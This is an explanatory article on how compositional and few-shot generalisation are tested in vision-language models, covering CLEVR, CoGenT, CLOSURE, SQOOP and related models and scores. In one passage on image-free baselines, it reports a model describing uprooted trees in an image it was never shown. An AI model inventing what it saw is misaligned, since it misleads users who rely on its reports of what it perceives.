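# Compositional and Few-Shot Generalisation in Visually Grounded Language Models, and How It Is Tested

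## What compositional generalisation means and how a test of it is built

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who knows purple cylinders and grey cubes will recognise a purple cube at first sight, and will understand the phrase "purple cube" without having heard it before. Papers often call this systematic generalisation. It is important in grounded language learning, where a model learns what words and sentences mean from the images or scenes they describe. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so no training set can show them all.

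The survey *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) illustrates compositional generalisation with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A person who has learned from experience what horses and stripes look like could identify a zebra on first seeing one, given only the description "horse with stripes". The new word gets its meaning from words the person already understands. Most experiments that test whether neural networks can do the same share a basic design.

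### A grid with missing cells

Suppose a model trains on pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, and the experimenter removes three of the nine combinations:

| | cube | sphere | cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| purple | held out | training | training |
| grey | training | held out | training |
| red | training | training | held out |

Each missing cell is a held-out combination, meaning one that the experimenter removes from training while keeping each of its parts. For example, a model that has seen purple things and cubes in training, but never a purple cube, has to name one at test time. Memorising the training cells one by one would not help it do this. That strategy could still earn a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark, which splits its pictures at random, so the same combinations appear in training and testing.

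*Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger grid of this kind, with eight colours and four shapes. Red spheres and grey cubes appear in training, but red cubes appear only in the test.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) formally defines compositional generalisation as generalisation to combinations that never appear in training, while the rules that turn a combination into an image and a label stay the same. The definition doesn't specify how much a test item must differ from the nearest training item. If objects vary in size, shape and colour, a held-out object may share two of its three properties with a training object, or only one. Camposampiero and colleagues varied this difference over more than 5,000 training runs on six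 datasets, keeping the number of training images and combinations fixed. No model generalised properly when the test contained property values absent from training, and almost every model was perfect when the combinations were familiar. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with the number of shared properties. Two papers that both report "accuracy on unseen combinations" may therefore have used tests of quite different difficulty.

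### One object or several

If a picture contains only one object, a model can correctly answer "red cube" by detecting red somewhere and a cube somewhere. This method cannot distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball, because both pictures contain the same two colours and the same two shapes. Telling them apart requires binding, which means assigning each attribute or role to the right object.

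Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, divide binding into two conditions. Under concept recognition, the model gives every colour and shape in the scene a higher score than any colour or shape that is absent. Under object recognition, it does the same for whole objects:

lowest score of any object in the scene > highest score of any object not in the scene

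A model binds if it meets both conditions. It could meet only the first if it represented a scene with a red cube and a blue ball as the sum of four vectors, one each for red, cube, blue and ball. The sum would be the same if the colours were swapped, so it would contain the ingredients but not which colour belongs to which object. Papers describe such a model as a "bag of words" or "bag of concepts".

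*Auto-Comp* (2026) tested 20 image-text matching models and found that accuracy was consistently high on scenes with one object but dropped on scenes with more. Success with a new colour on a single shape is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new arrangements of several objects.

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Relational Structural Causal Models* that data on seen arrangements of objects cannot by itself determine what is true of an unseen one. In one of their examples, a simulated street, each car in the training data responds to at most one signal. Under one possible rule, a car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk". Under another, it brakes if an odd number of them do. The rules agree when a car has at most one signal, so more data of that kind would not help to choose between them. But if a car has two signals, both showing "walk", and nobody is crossing, it brakes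 with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. A learner therefore needs some prior assumption about how parts combine, and a compositional test in effect checks whether the model's assumptions match the experimenter's.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Sentences need binding too, since "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words in different roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that anyone who understands one of these sentences can understand the other, a property they called systematicity. They argued that we should expect systematicity if sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of reusable parts. It would be hard to explain if people learned a language by memorising a huge phrase book, because one can learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. They thought the point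 held for animals as well, and doubted that a creature could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but be unable to learn the reverse.

They were criticising connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They argued that a network of weighted connections has no such parts built in, so nothing guarantees that a network with the first ability will also have the second. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps as the hardware on which a system of symbols runs.

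The argument is about what an architecture guarantees, but a network might learn to behave systematically without that guarantee. That possibility is why the paper gave experimenters a question to investigate. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models offered as answers to the challenge within a few years, and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. A test with held-out combinations makes part of the dispute measurable, because it checks whether a given network, trained in a given way, gains the second ability along with the first.

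### What a test can withhold

The simplest combination to withhold from training is an attribute and an object, such as "red cube". The next simplest is a triple of object, relation and object. Pearson and colleagues withhold some triples, such as "cube left sphere", but every shape still appears in other triples during training. The choice of wrong answers matters a lot, because a model that detects only a cube and a sphere can rule out any option that mentions a cone.

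A test can also withhold a type of question or sentence from training. In *COVR*, Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) generated questions and statements about photographs. The training data in one split included "All birds are black" and "No man that is next to a horse is standing". It therefore contained the word "all", and long descriptions after other quantifiers, but never the two together, as in the test statement "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black". Captions written by people do not fall into such clear types. In *Visually Grounded Concept Composition*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2021) parsed them into templates such as "[noun phrase] running on [noun phrase]" and then chose the test captions whose mix of templates differed most from that of the training captions, which makes novelty a matter of degree.

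Whole words are different. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that vocabulary does work like a phrase book, because knowing what "cat" refers to doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". A learner needs at least one example of the thing, unless somebody describes it, as with the zebra. Psychologists call it fast mapping when a child attaches a new word to an unfamiliar object after one or very few exposures, and researchers have borrowed the term for models.

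### Zero-shot and few-shot tests

A zero-shot test uses a combination or class that did not appear in the training data. Its difficulty depends heavily on the answer options. In the two-object zero-shot test of Pearson and colleagues, the model picks the right label from three, all of them unseen combinations. In a generalised zero-shot test, the options also include seen combinations, so a model biased towards familiar labels may wrongly choose one. Their generalised version has five options, two of which are foils. A foil, or hard negative, is a wrong caption or image made to differ from the right one in a single respect. For a picture of a yellow cube and a cyan cone, the foils are "yellow cone" and "cyan cube", and only a model that binds each colour to its shape can reliably reject them.

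A few-shot test is given after the model has seen a small, stated number of examples. In the older procedure, the examples are in the training set and change the model's weights. COVR's few-shot splits, for instance, keep 250 examples of a question type that is otherwise missing from training. In the newer procedure, called in-context learning, the examples are in the prompt. The experimenter might show the model two pictures labelled with an invented word, then ask which of several further pictures the word fits. These examples don't change the weights, and their effect lasts only as long as the prompt. "Few-shot" scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

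### Three kinds of model

Most of the early experiments use networks trained from scratch on one task, often visual question answering, which means answering questions about images. Such a network starts from random weights and typically picks its answer from a fixed list. Some include an image recogniser that has already been trained, but the experimenter still controls every question-and-answer pair. Experiments on these networks are the best way to find out what causes generalisation, but they provide little direct evidence about the systems people use now.

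Dual encoders turn an image and a text into separate vectors and score the match by the similarity of the two. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The similarity of an image vector *f* and a text vector *q* is the cosine of the angle between them, *f*·*q* / (‖*f*‖‖*q*‖). In contrastive training, a batch of *N* images and their *N* captions allows *N*² pairings, and each step raises the similarity of the *N* correct ones and lowers that of the other *N*² − *N*. The wrong captions in a batch usually describe quite different scenes, so a model can do well by recognising individual objects and colours, and training does little to teach it which object had which colour.

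Generative vision-language models, which include today's general-purpose assistants, are language models that take images as input and write text. They can follow instructions, reason in writing before they answer, and learn from examples in the prompt. A few pre-trained models, including ViLT and VisualBERT, fall between the last two groups because they process image and text together but choose or score an answer instead of writing one.

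### Controls

A score on held-out combinations means little without baselines to compare it with. One baseline is chance, which is a third with three options and a fifth with five. Guessing the most common answer can beat chance when some answers are more common than others. On COVR, always giving the most common answer scores 26.8%, and giving the most common answer for each question template scores 41.5%.

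A text-only baseline gives a model the words but not the image. It reveals shortcuts, which are regularities in the data that yield the right answer without the ability being tested. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without seeing the pictures. The paper also shows that this baseline can understate the problem when the model hasn't been trained on the benchmark's text. On VSI-Bench, whose questions are generated from templates, as those in compositional tests often are, training a text-only model on the text of other test questions raised its score by 17.9 points.

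Some recent benchmarks are hard to pass without the images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) re-ran GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts, though it passed 67 at least once. When one question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, the model guessed a flash flood and then described uprooted trees it could not have seen.

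Removing combinations also makes the training set smaller, so a model may do worse simply because it has less data. Researchers can control for this by training a second, unrestricted model on the same amount of data with no combinations withheld. COVR's generalisation score measures the share of the gap between the text-only baseline and the unrestricted model that the tested model closes.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained a question-only baseline and an "oracle", a network that receives a list of every object's true properties instead of an image. The oracle was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but its accuracy on held-out ones dropped notably when it had trained on a small part of the grid. Errors in perception cannot explain this drop, because the oracle was given the correct properties,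 so at least some of the difficulty lies in recombining them.

Finally, testing people shows whether the questions have clear answers. People scored 91.9% on a sample of 160 COVR questions, after crowd workers had rejected 17% of the automatically generated evaluation questions as invalid. Pearson and colleagues kept only "left" and "right" as relations, because even people often cannot tell which of two shapes is further forward.

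### When is a combination really unseen?

An experimenter who trains a network from scratch chooses the combinations it sees and so knows which are missing. With a model trained on web data, it is much harder to know whether a combination is unseen. Pearson and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without red cubes, but CLIP had already been trained on 400 million captioned images. Red cubes are common, so the combination was new to the fine-tuning but probably not to the model. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulty and tries to gauge earlier exposure indirectly, by comparing scores on a random split with scores on the compositional one. A gap between them shows that the compositional split is harder, but not that its combinations were new to the model.

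The direct method is to search the training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP models whose training sets are public. They took 945 nouns and counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then kept the test photographs whose objects each occurred somewhere in training but never all together. When the task was to find the image for a caption, 17–44% of the test items qualified, and the models did about as well on them as on familiar combinations. This is encouraging, but the test covered only which objects appear in the same picture, not which object had which colour.

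The evidence on binding suggests the opposite. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined the attribute questions of ARO, a test in which a model must prefer a correct caption to one with its attributes swapped. They used COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, as a stand-in for the data on which researchers fine-tune such models. The correct captions overlapped with attribute-object pairings in COCO 79.8% of the time, and the swapped ones 41.8%. Only 1.2% of the questions had no overlap. A model could therefore often pick the right caption because its pairings were familiar. On synthetic scenes, where they controlled which pairings each model had seen, the accuracy of nine CLIP versions fell steadily from fully seen to fully unseen pairings. Images overlap too. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026)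 points out that ARO, SugarCrepe and several other benchmarks take their pictures from COCO or from Visual Genome, another standard collection.

Combinations are sparse even in LAION-400M, a public web dataset as large as CLIP's, and *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) argues that this sparsity pushes models towards memorising the frequent ones. Finding out which combinations are missing requires access to the training data, which the companies behind the leading generative models do not publish. Experimenters can test those models with invented words or with rendered scenes too odd to have a counterpart on the web. If they use ordinary photographs and words, they can at best argue that a combination is probably new.

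## CLEVR: questions about shapes in colours never seen together

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is one of the most widely used tests of compositional generalisation. It contains 100,000 computer-generated images of blocks and about a million questions, each with a small program that computes its answer. The dataset is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Models had similarly relied on cues in earlier collections of photographs, where the answer to a question about what covers the ground was often "snow".

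### How CLEVR makes images and questions

Each image starts as a list of three to ten objects. A script picks each object's shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), size (small or large), material (shiny metal or matte rubber), colour (one of eight) and position at random, and 3D software renders the scene. The list records everything in the picture, so a computer can work out the answer to a question from the list alone. Spatial words have deliberately simple definitions. For example, one object is "behind" another if it is further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground.

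The questions come from 90 families. Each family has one program template and about four wordings with slots, such as "How many [colour] [material] things are there?" The generator fills the slots, runs the program on the list of objects and stores the answer. It discards questions with no clear answer, such as one about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when there are several such cubes. It also discards that question if the scene has only one cube, because a model could then ignore the sphere. Finally, it evens out the answers within each family, so that guessing the most common one doesn't help. This worked well for questions about an object's colour, on which a text-only baseline scored about 12.5%, or one in eight, but less well for counting questions, on which it scored 42%.

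### One question, step by step

Johnson and colleagues work through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The program has seven steps:

1. `scene` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_shape` keeps only the cylinder.
3. `unique` checks that exactly one object is left.
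4. `relate` returns everything behind the cylinder, which is the large cube.
5. `filter_shape` keeps only cubes, so the large cube stays.
6. `unique` checks again that there is one object.
7. `query_color` returns "brown".

Because both cubes are brown, a model could reach the same answer in fewer steps. To measure how often this happens, the researchers shortened each program by removing steps, innermost first, and feeding the whole scene into the steps that remained. (They let later steps accept several objects at once, since otherwise a shortened program would often fail at `unique`.) The shortest version that still gives the right answer is the "effective question". Here it is "What color is the cube?", which takes four steps. Without the cube filter, the program would return both brown and grey, so the pruning stops there.

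The original question is still fair, since a person would need the whole phrase to know which cube it refers to. But the analysis changes how to interpret scores on long questions. When the researchers sorted questions about attributes by the length of the full program, accuracy seemed unrelated to length, as if the models could handle any number of steps. When they sorted the questions by effective length, every model made more errors on longer ones.

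Spatial questions allowed a similar shortcut. A model can often find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture. The best model did significantly worse on attribute questions once the researchers excluded those it could answer this way.

### Swapping the colours of cubes and cylinders

The main CLEVR dataset uses a random split, so it doesn't test compositional generalisation. For that, Johnson and colleagues made two more versions, known together as CoGenT, in which the colours of cubes and cylinders are restricted:

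| | Condition A (training) | Condition B (test) |
|---|---|---|
| cubes | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| cylinders | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| spheres | all eight colours | all eight colours |

This split withholds eight of the 24 pairs of colour and shape. Spheres keep all their colours, so each colour appears on two shapes in training. Without spheres, every red object in training would be a cylinder, and a model would have little evidence that "red" refers to a colour. Spheres are also a control, because they come in the same colours in both conditions. A drop in accuracy on spheres would suggest some cause other than the new combinations.

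The best of the original models combined an image recogniser, a network that reads the question, and an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of the image. After training on Condition A, it answered questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders with 85% accuracy in Condition A but 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres was about the same in both conditions. On questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the weaker models' accuracy did not fall.

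A red metal cube is equally new to the model whether the question is about its material or its colour, but Condition A could mislead the model only about colour. In Condition A, an object's material was unrelated to its shape, so knowing that something was a cube gave no clue about whether it was metal. But every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, so being a cube was strong evidence against being red. In Condition B, that evidence always favours a wrong answer. A model that chose only among the colours it had seen on a shape would score zero, so this model, which scored 51%, was still using a good deal of information from the image. The word "cube" in the question could also mislead the model, because in Condition A it rules out four of the eight colours.

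Nothing in Condition A shows that cubes can be red, so calling this a mistake in learning is a little unfair. Models that already treat colour and shape as independent have an advantage on this test.

### Later results on CoGenT

Later models were nearly perfect on Condition A but still did much worse on Condition B. This was true even of NS-VQA, which converts the image into a table of objects and the question into a program, then runs the program exactly. *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022) lists its accuracy as 99.8% on A and 63.9% on B. The same kinds of program work in both conditions, so the errors probably arise when the system reads the image, for example if it lists a red cube as blue in the table.

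Cao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees*, had more success by following the grammar of the question, using a standard parser to arrange its words in a tree. Their network starts at the outer branches, finds the part of the image that fits each word, and passes the result to the word above. It scored 83.5% on Condition B. In one example it located three purple cubes, although it had never seen a purple cube in training.

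Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, changed the training data instead of the network. They first compressed each image into a 16 × 16 grid of codes drawn from a set of 32. Then they used a statistical method from machine translation to find which codes go with which words. During training, they repeatedly chose two words of the same type, such as "yellow" and "green", and swapped them throughout an example, together with the matching codes in the image. They proved that the new example is always correct if correctness depends only on the types of the words and codes and on which of them match.

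The swap has to go both ways to keep the right answer the same. If a picture contains one yellow and one green object and the question is how many things are green, turning yellow into green without the reverse would change the answer from 1 to 2. Two-way swapping raised a transformer's accuracy on Condition B from 73.3% to 85.9%, while one-way replacement raised it to 84.4%.

This is a real improvement, but it changes what the test measures. Swapping "blue" and "red" in a scene with a blue cube produces a red cube, at least in the form of codes. The network therefore trains on the held-out combinations, even though it never receives an image from Condition B. The result shows that a program can work out from Condition A that colours are interchangeable and then create the missing examples itself.

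Outside data can have a similar effect. When Yamada and colleagues gave a transformer image features from an object detector trained on the photographs of Visual Genome, its accuracy on B rose from 78.9% to 87.5%. These photographs show objects in many colours, so they provide evidence about colour and shape that Condition A lacks. By comparison, *Learning to Reason Iteratively and Parallelly for Complex Visual Reasoning Scenarios* (Jaiswal, Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports 80.3% for IPRM, a new network that works through a question in repeated steps, performing several operations at a time.

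These are the overall scores of models that had no training on Condition B. They cover all types of question, including those about spheres, so they can't be compared with the 51% for colour questions.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 99.8% | 63.9% | Yamada and colleagues |
| network with attention, as in 2016 | 80.3% | 68.7% | Cao and colleagues |
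| MDETR, a transformer that also learns to locate objects | 99.7% | 76.2% | Yamada and colleagues |
| MAC, a network that reasons in repeated steps | 99.0% | 78.3% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| IPRM | 99.1% | 80.3% | Jaiswal and colleagues |
| parse-tree network | 97.4% | 83.5% | Cao and colleagues |
| transformer with swapped words | not given | 85.9% | Akyürek and Andreas |
| transformer with features from photographs | not given | 87.5% | Yamada and colleagues |

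Some papers also report accuracy on Condition B after fine-tuning on it, which measures how quickly a model learns the new combinations. In *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning*, Jayram, Marois and colleagues (2019) trained several models on A and then briefly on 30,000 samples from B. The models scored around 75% on B before this extra training. Afterwards they all did better on B but worse on A. Their accuracy on A should not have fallen if they had learned to treat colour and shape separately, so they seem to have partly replaced the associations between colour and shape in A with those in B.

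### CLOSURE: new questions about familiar scenes

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same kind of image and changes the structure of the questions, whereas CoGenT changes the images. By 2019, several models scored 97–99% on CLEVR, which might suggest that they could answer any question made from its vocabulary and phrases.

They focused on phrases that pick out an object by comparing it with another, such as "the cube that is the same size as the ball". CLEVR contains many of these, but only in certain positions. For example, it never uses "and" or "or" to join such a phrase to another description, although it often does this with spatial phrases such as "left of the ball". They found seven places where replacing a spatial phrase with a "same as" phrase produces a question that CLEVR's generator could never make, and wrote a test of 3,600 questions for each. To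 see how much of any error was due to the new structure, they also tested the models on the most similar questions that CLEVR contains.

The table gives an example of each test, with average scores for MAC and NS-VQA. NS-VQA scored 100% on the similar CLEVR questions in every row.

| Example of the new structure | MAC on similar CLEVR questions | MAC on CLOSURE | NS-VQA on CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
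| Is there a cube that is the same size as the ball behind the cylinder? | 98.8% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Is there a ball behind the cube that is the same size as the cylinder? | 98.8% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same material as the cylinder? | 99.2% | 65.3% | 96.1% |
| There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same material as the thing behind the cylinder? | 98.9% | 66.2% | 95.4% |
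| What material is the thing that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cube? | 98.9% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| How many things are balls or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder? | 95.3% | 75.2% | 69.5% |
| How many things are balls behind the cube or cylinders that are the same size as the red thing? | 91.6% | 70.4% | 50.4% |

MAC did well on the first structure, but its accuracy fell by 20 to 35 points on the others. Some of the lower scores are close to chance, which is 50% on the third and fourth tests because their answers are yes or no. In the last two tests, the answer is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so chance is 33.3%. FiLM, another network that had scored 97% on CLEVR, got 34.4% and 35.2% on these two.

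NS-VQA failed for a different reason than on CoGenT. The images were familiar this time, but it had trouble translating questions into programs, especially questions containing "and" or "or". An older version of neural module networks, which assemble a network for each question from reusable parts, lost accuracy even when the researchers supplied the correct program.

Ten copies of MAC trained in the same way differed by only about a tenth of a point on ordinary CLEVR questions, but their scores on the "and" test had a standard deviation of 25 points. Training on CLEVR evidently doesn't determine how a network should treat the new structure, so how a particular copy treats it is largely a matter of luck.

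A few examples helped a great deal. Bahdanau and colleagues added 36 questions of each type to the training set, 252 in all, and repeated them 300 times because the CLEVR set was much larger. In this few-shot test, MAC rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" questions, but only to 80.7% on the first type of comparison. NS-VQA scored essentially 100% on all seven tests when the new examples came with their programs. Without the programs, it rose only from 33.3% to 51.2% on the "and" questions, because its search almost never tried the right program, which left the model little to learn from.

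### Latent trees

In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) recovered most of the lost accuracy with a model called Grounded Latent Trees (GLT). Like the parse-tree network, GLT builds up the meaning of a question from its phrases, but it receives no grammar or programs and must learn a useful tree from the questions, images and answers alone.

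For every span of words in the question, GLT computes a vector that represents the span's meaning and, for each object in the image, the probability that the span refers to that object. For "red cube", this probability should be high for each red cube and low for every other object.

The model starts with single words and moves on to longer and longer phrases. A phrase of several words can divide in more than one place: "left of the cube" could be "left" + "of the cube" or "left of" + "the cube". GLT tries every division *k*, computes a vector **h**ₖ for each, and takes a weighted average:

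**h** = Σₖ αₖ**h**ₖ, where αₖ is proportional to exp(**s**·**h**ₖ)

The learned vector **s** determines which divisions get the most weight. Because the model doesn't have to pick a single division, ordinary training can adjust the weights gradually. The tree is called "latent" because it exists only in these weights.

GLT combines the object probabilities of the two parts with a mixture of four operations. It can keep one part and skip the other, which is useful for phrases like "there is a". It can take the intersection, using the lower of the two probabilities for each object, or the union, using the higher. The fourth operation uses the objects' visual features to handle phrases such as "left of the ball" or "same size as the cube".

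The model computes the meaning of a phrase only from the words inside it, so "same size as the cube" gets the same vector whether it follows "and" or stands in a simpler question. An ordinary network reads the whole question at once, so it can learn a separate way to handle the phrase in each setting where it occurs, which leaves it without a way to handle the phrase in a new setting.

GLT scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE, where MAC scored 72.4% and FiLM 60.1%. Further experiments support the explanation. When the researchers let each word's vector depend on the whole question, accuracy on CLOSURE's development set fell from 96.1% to 87.5%. When they replaced the step-by-step construction of phrase vectors with a standard network that reads the phrase in order, accuracy fell to 83.5%. Accuracy on CLEVR stayed above 97% in both cases, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed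 the difference.

Bogin and colleagues noticed that one of CLOSURE's seven question types is ambiguous. In "a ball behind the cube that is the same size as the cylinder", the phrase about size could describe either the ball or the cube, but CLOSURE accepts only the cube. They rescored GLT, MAC and FiLM, accepting either reading if a model used it consistently. GLT relies on an object detector trained on labelled CLEVR scenes, and its designers added the intersection and union operations specifically for CLEVR. Without those two operations it still averaged 91.8%, though its results varied much more between runs. On CLEVR-Humans, which has questions people wrote about the same kind of image, GLT scored 76.2% and MAC scored 81.5%.

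GLT's approach is also limited in principle, because some questions require steps that don't correspond to any phrase in the question. For example, to answer "What is the most common shape?", a model has to group the objects by shape, count each group and compare the counts, but the question contains no phrases from which the tree could build these steps.

### Two separate difficulties

Yamada and colleagues ran the same models on both tests and found that what helps on one may do little for the other. Their modular transformer has a separate component for each operation, such as filtering or counting, and receives the correct program for every question. Its best version scored 95.4% on CLOSURE, against 64.5% for a standard transformer that also received the programs. It had no advantage on Condition B of CoGenT, scoring 80.1% against 81.7%. The features from photographs helped more on CoGenT,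 where they added between 6 and 9 points. They added less than 5 on CLOSURE, and nothing for the standard transformer with programs.

A model may therefore be able to recombine the parts of a sentence but not the properties of an object, or the other way round. Neither score alone justifies a general claim about whether a model generalises compositionally.

### What the tests can say about current models

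A high score on either test would be weak evidence of compositional generalisation in today's generative vision-language models, because they have almost certainly seen red cubes and may have trained on CLEVR itself, which has been public for years.

A low score would be easier to interpret than a high one, since familiarity with CLEVR could only have raised it. *Zero-Shot Visual Reasoning by Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested general-purpose models on ordinary CLEVR questions without training them on the dataset. The largest GPT model and Google's Gemini answered roughly 45–59% correctly, far below the 92.6% that people achieve. Those models are now several generations old, so the result shows only that general-purpose models of that time struggled with CLEVR's questions even when no combination was deliberately withheld.

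## SQOOP: training on a few object pairs and testing on all of them

CLOSURE moved a familiar phrase to a new place in the question. A year earlier, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, built a much simpler test called SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs), in which every question has the same form and only the pair of objects is new. They wanted to know whether a network needs built-in structure that matches the task, or whether a general-purpose network can learn that structure from examples.

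### The task

Each image contains five characters, drawn from the 26 letters and ten digits and placed at random. The question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is A left of B?" The model receives the question as just three symbols (A, left of, B), so it doesn't have to parse any grammar. Half the answers are "yes", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

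When the right answer is "no", the image still contains both A and B, so a model can't answer just by checking whether they are present. Distractor characters also appear to the left of B and to the right of A. From left to right, the image might show K, B, A and 7. A model that only checks whether A has something to its right, or B something to its left, will wrongly answer "yes". To answer correctly, it has to find both characters and compare their positions.

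Any of the 36 characters can come first, any of the other 35 can come second, and there are four relations, which gives 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. For training, the researchers randomly pick *k* partners for each first character and combine them with all four relations:

training questions = 36 × 4 × *k*

test questions = 36 × 4 × (35 − *k*)

With one partner, training has 144 questions and the test has the other 4,896. The researchers also made versions with 2, 4, 8 and 18 partners, and a control version with all 35. Every version has about a million training examples. With one partner, that is nearly 7,000 images per question, so a lack of images would not explain a model's failure. Held-out pairs can appear together in training images, as long as no training question asks about them. In CoGenT, by contrast, the test images contain new kinds of object.

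### How few partners mislead a model

Suppose A's only partner is B. Every training question that starts with A ends with B, so the first symbol determines the last. A network could ignore the last symbol, or treat "A and B" as a single unit, and still get every training question right. Given the test question "Is A left of S?", the network may look for B, which might not even be in the image. If A has two partners, ignoring the last symbol causes errors in training, which pushes the network to use it.

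Choosing partners at random adds another difficulty. When each character has one partner, an average of about 13 of the 36 characters never come second in a training question, although all of them come first in some.

### Neural module networks

A neural module network assembles a separate network for each question out of small trained networks called modules, each of which does one job. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, give the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?", which takes five modules:

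1. `attend[red]` produces a heat map with high values where the image shows something red.
2. `attend[circle]` does the same for circles.
3. `re-attend[above]` shifts the circle map upwards, so that it covers the areas above circles.
4. `combine[and]` keeps the areas that are high on both maps.
5. `measure[is]` answers "yes" if anything is left.

The layout is the choice of modules and the connections between them. The parametrisation is how the question's words determine what each module does, for example making one `attend` module look for red and another for circles. Andreas and colleagues took the layout from a standard grammar parser. They trained all the modules together on questions and answers, without separately training any module to recognise red.

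For SQOOP, Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules of the same type, one for each symbol in the question. They set by hand which module received which symbol, and then compared different connections:

| Layout | Network for "Is A left of B?" |
|---|---|
| tree | left-of( A(image), B(image) ) |
| chain | left-of( B( A(image) ) ) |
| chain with shortcuts | left-of( B( A(image), image ), image ) |

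In the tree, the module for B receives only the image, so it produces the same output whichever character comes first. In the chain, it receives the output of the module for A. If only one or two characters come before B in training, the module for B is never trained on output from the other characters' modules.

### FiLM and MAC

Later versions of module networks learned to predict the layout from the question, but they needed thousands of correct layouts as examples. FiLM and MAC were designed to avoid this requirement.

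Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, argued that a model made of general-purpose components would be useful for more kinds of task. In FiLM, one network reads the question and uses it to adjust a second network that processes the image. The image network produces many feature maps, each of which records where some learned feature appears. For each map *F*, the question network predicts a scale γ and a shift β, and replaces the map with

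γ*F* + β

A large γ strengthens a feature, and a γ of zero removes its variation across the image. For a question about red things, the model could therefore amplify the feature maps that respond to red.

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) went further and argued that module networks generalise worse because of their rigid structure and specialised modules. Its network, MAC, repeats one general-purpose step. In each step, a control unit selects which words of the question to focus on, a read unit retrieves relevant information from the image, and a write unit adds it to a memory for the next step. The network learns by itself what to do at each step.

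On CLEVR's random split, FiLM scored 97.7% and MAC 98.9%, while a module network trained with 700,000 example programs scored 96.9%. These scores seemed to favour FiLM and MAC, but a random split can't show which approach handles new combinations better.

### Results with one partner

The tree-shaped module networks solved every version of SQOOP, including the one with a single partner. On that version, MAC got 13.67% of the test questions wrong and FiLM 34.73%. Both had error rates below 1% on the control version, so they could learn the task. Even with 18 partners, some MAC and FiLM runs had error rates of about 2%, which Bahdanau and colleagues considered a failure given how simple the questions are.

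MAC's error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. In 3 of 15 runs, its error was only about 0.5%. In the successful runs, one of MAC's steps focused strongly on the first character and another on the second. Doubling the width of the network cut the average error to 4.62%, but the results still varied widely. Reducing MAC from twelve steps to one raised the error to 28.67%. MAC can evidently represent a solution that works for all pairs, but, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, training is not guaranteed to find it.

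With only one partner per object in training, the chain did barely better than chance, although it had the same modules as the tree, with the same symbols assigned to them. It learned the task easily when training included all the pairs. Five copies of the chain, trained in the same way, hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, which suggests that their answers to new pairs were close to random. The chain with shortcuts did about as well as the generic models. Having modules is therefore not enough to generalise to new pairs, which depends mostly on how the modules are connected.

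### When the network has to find the structure

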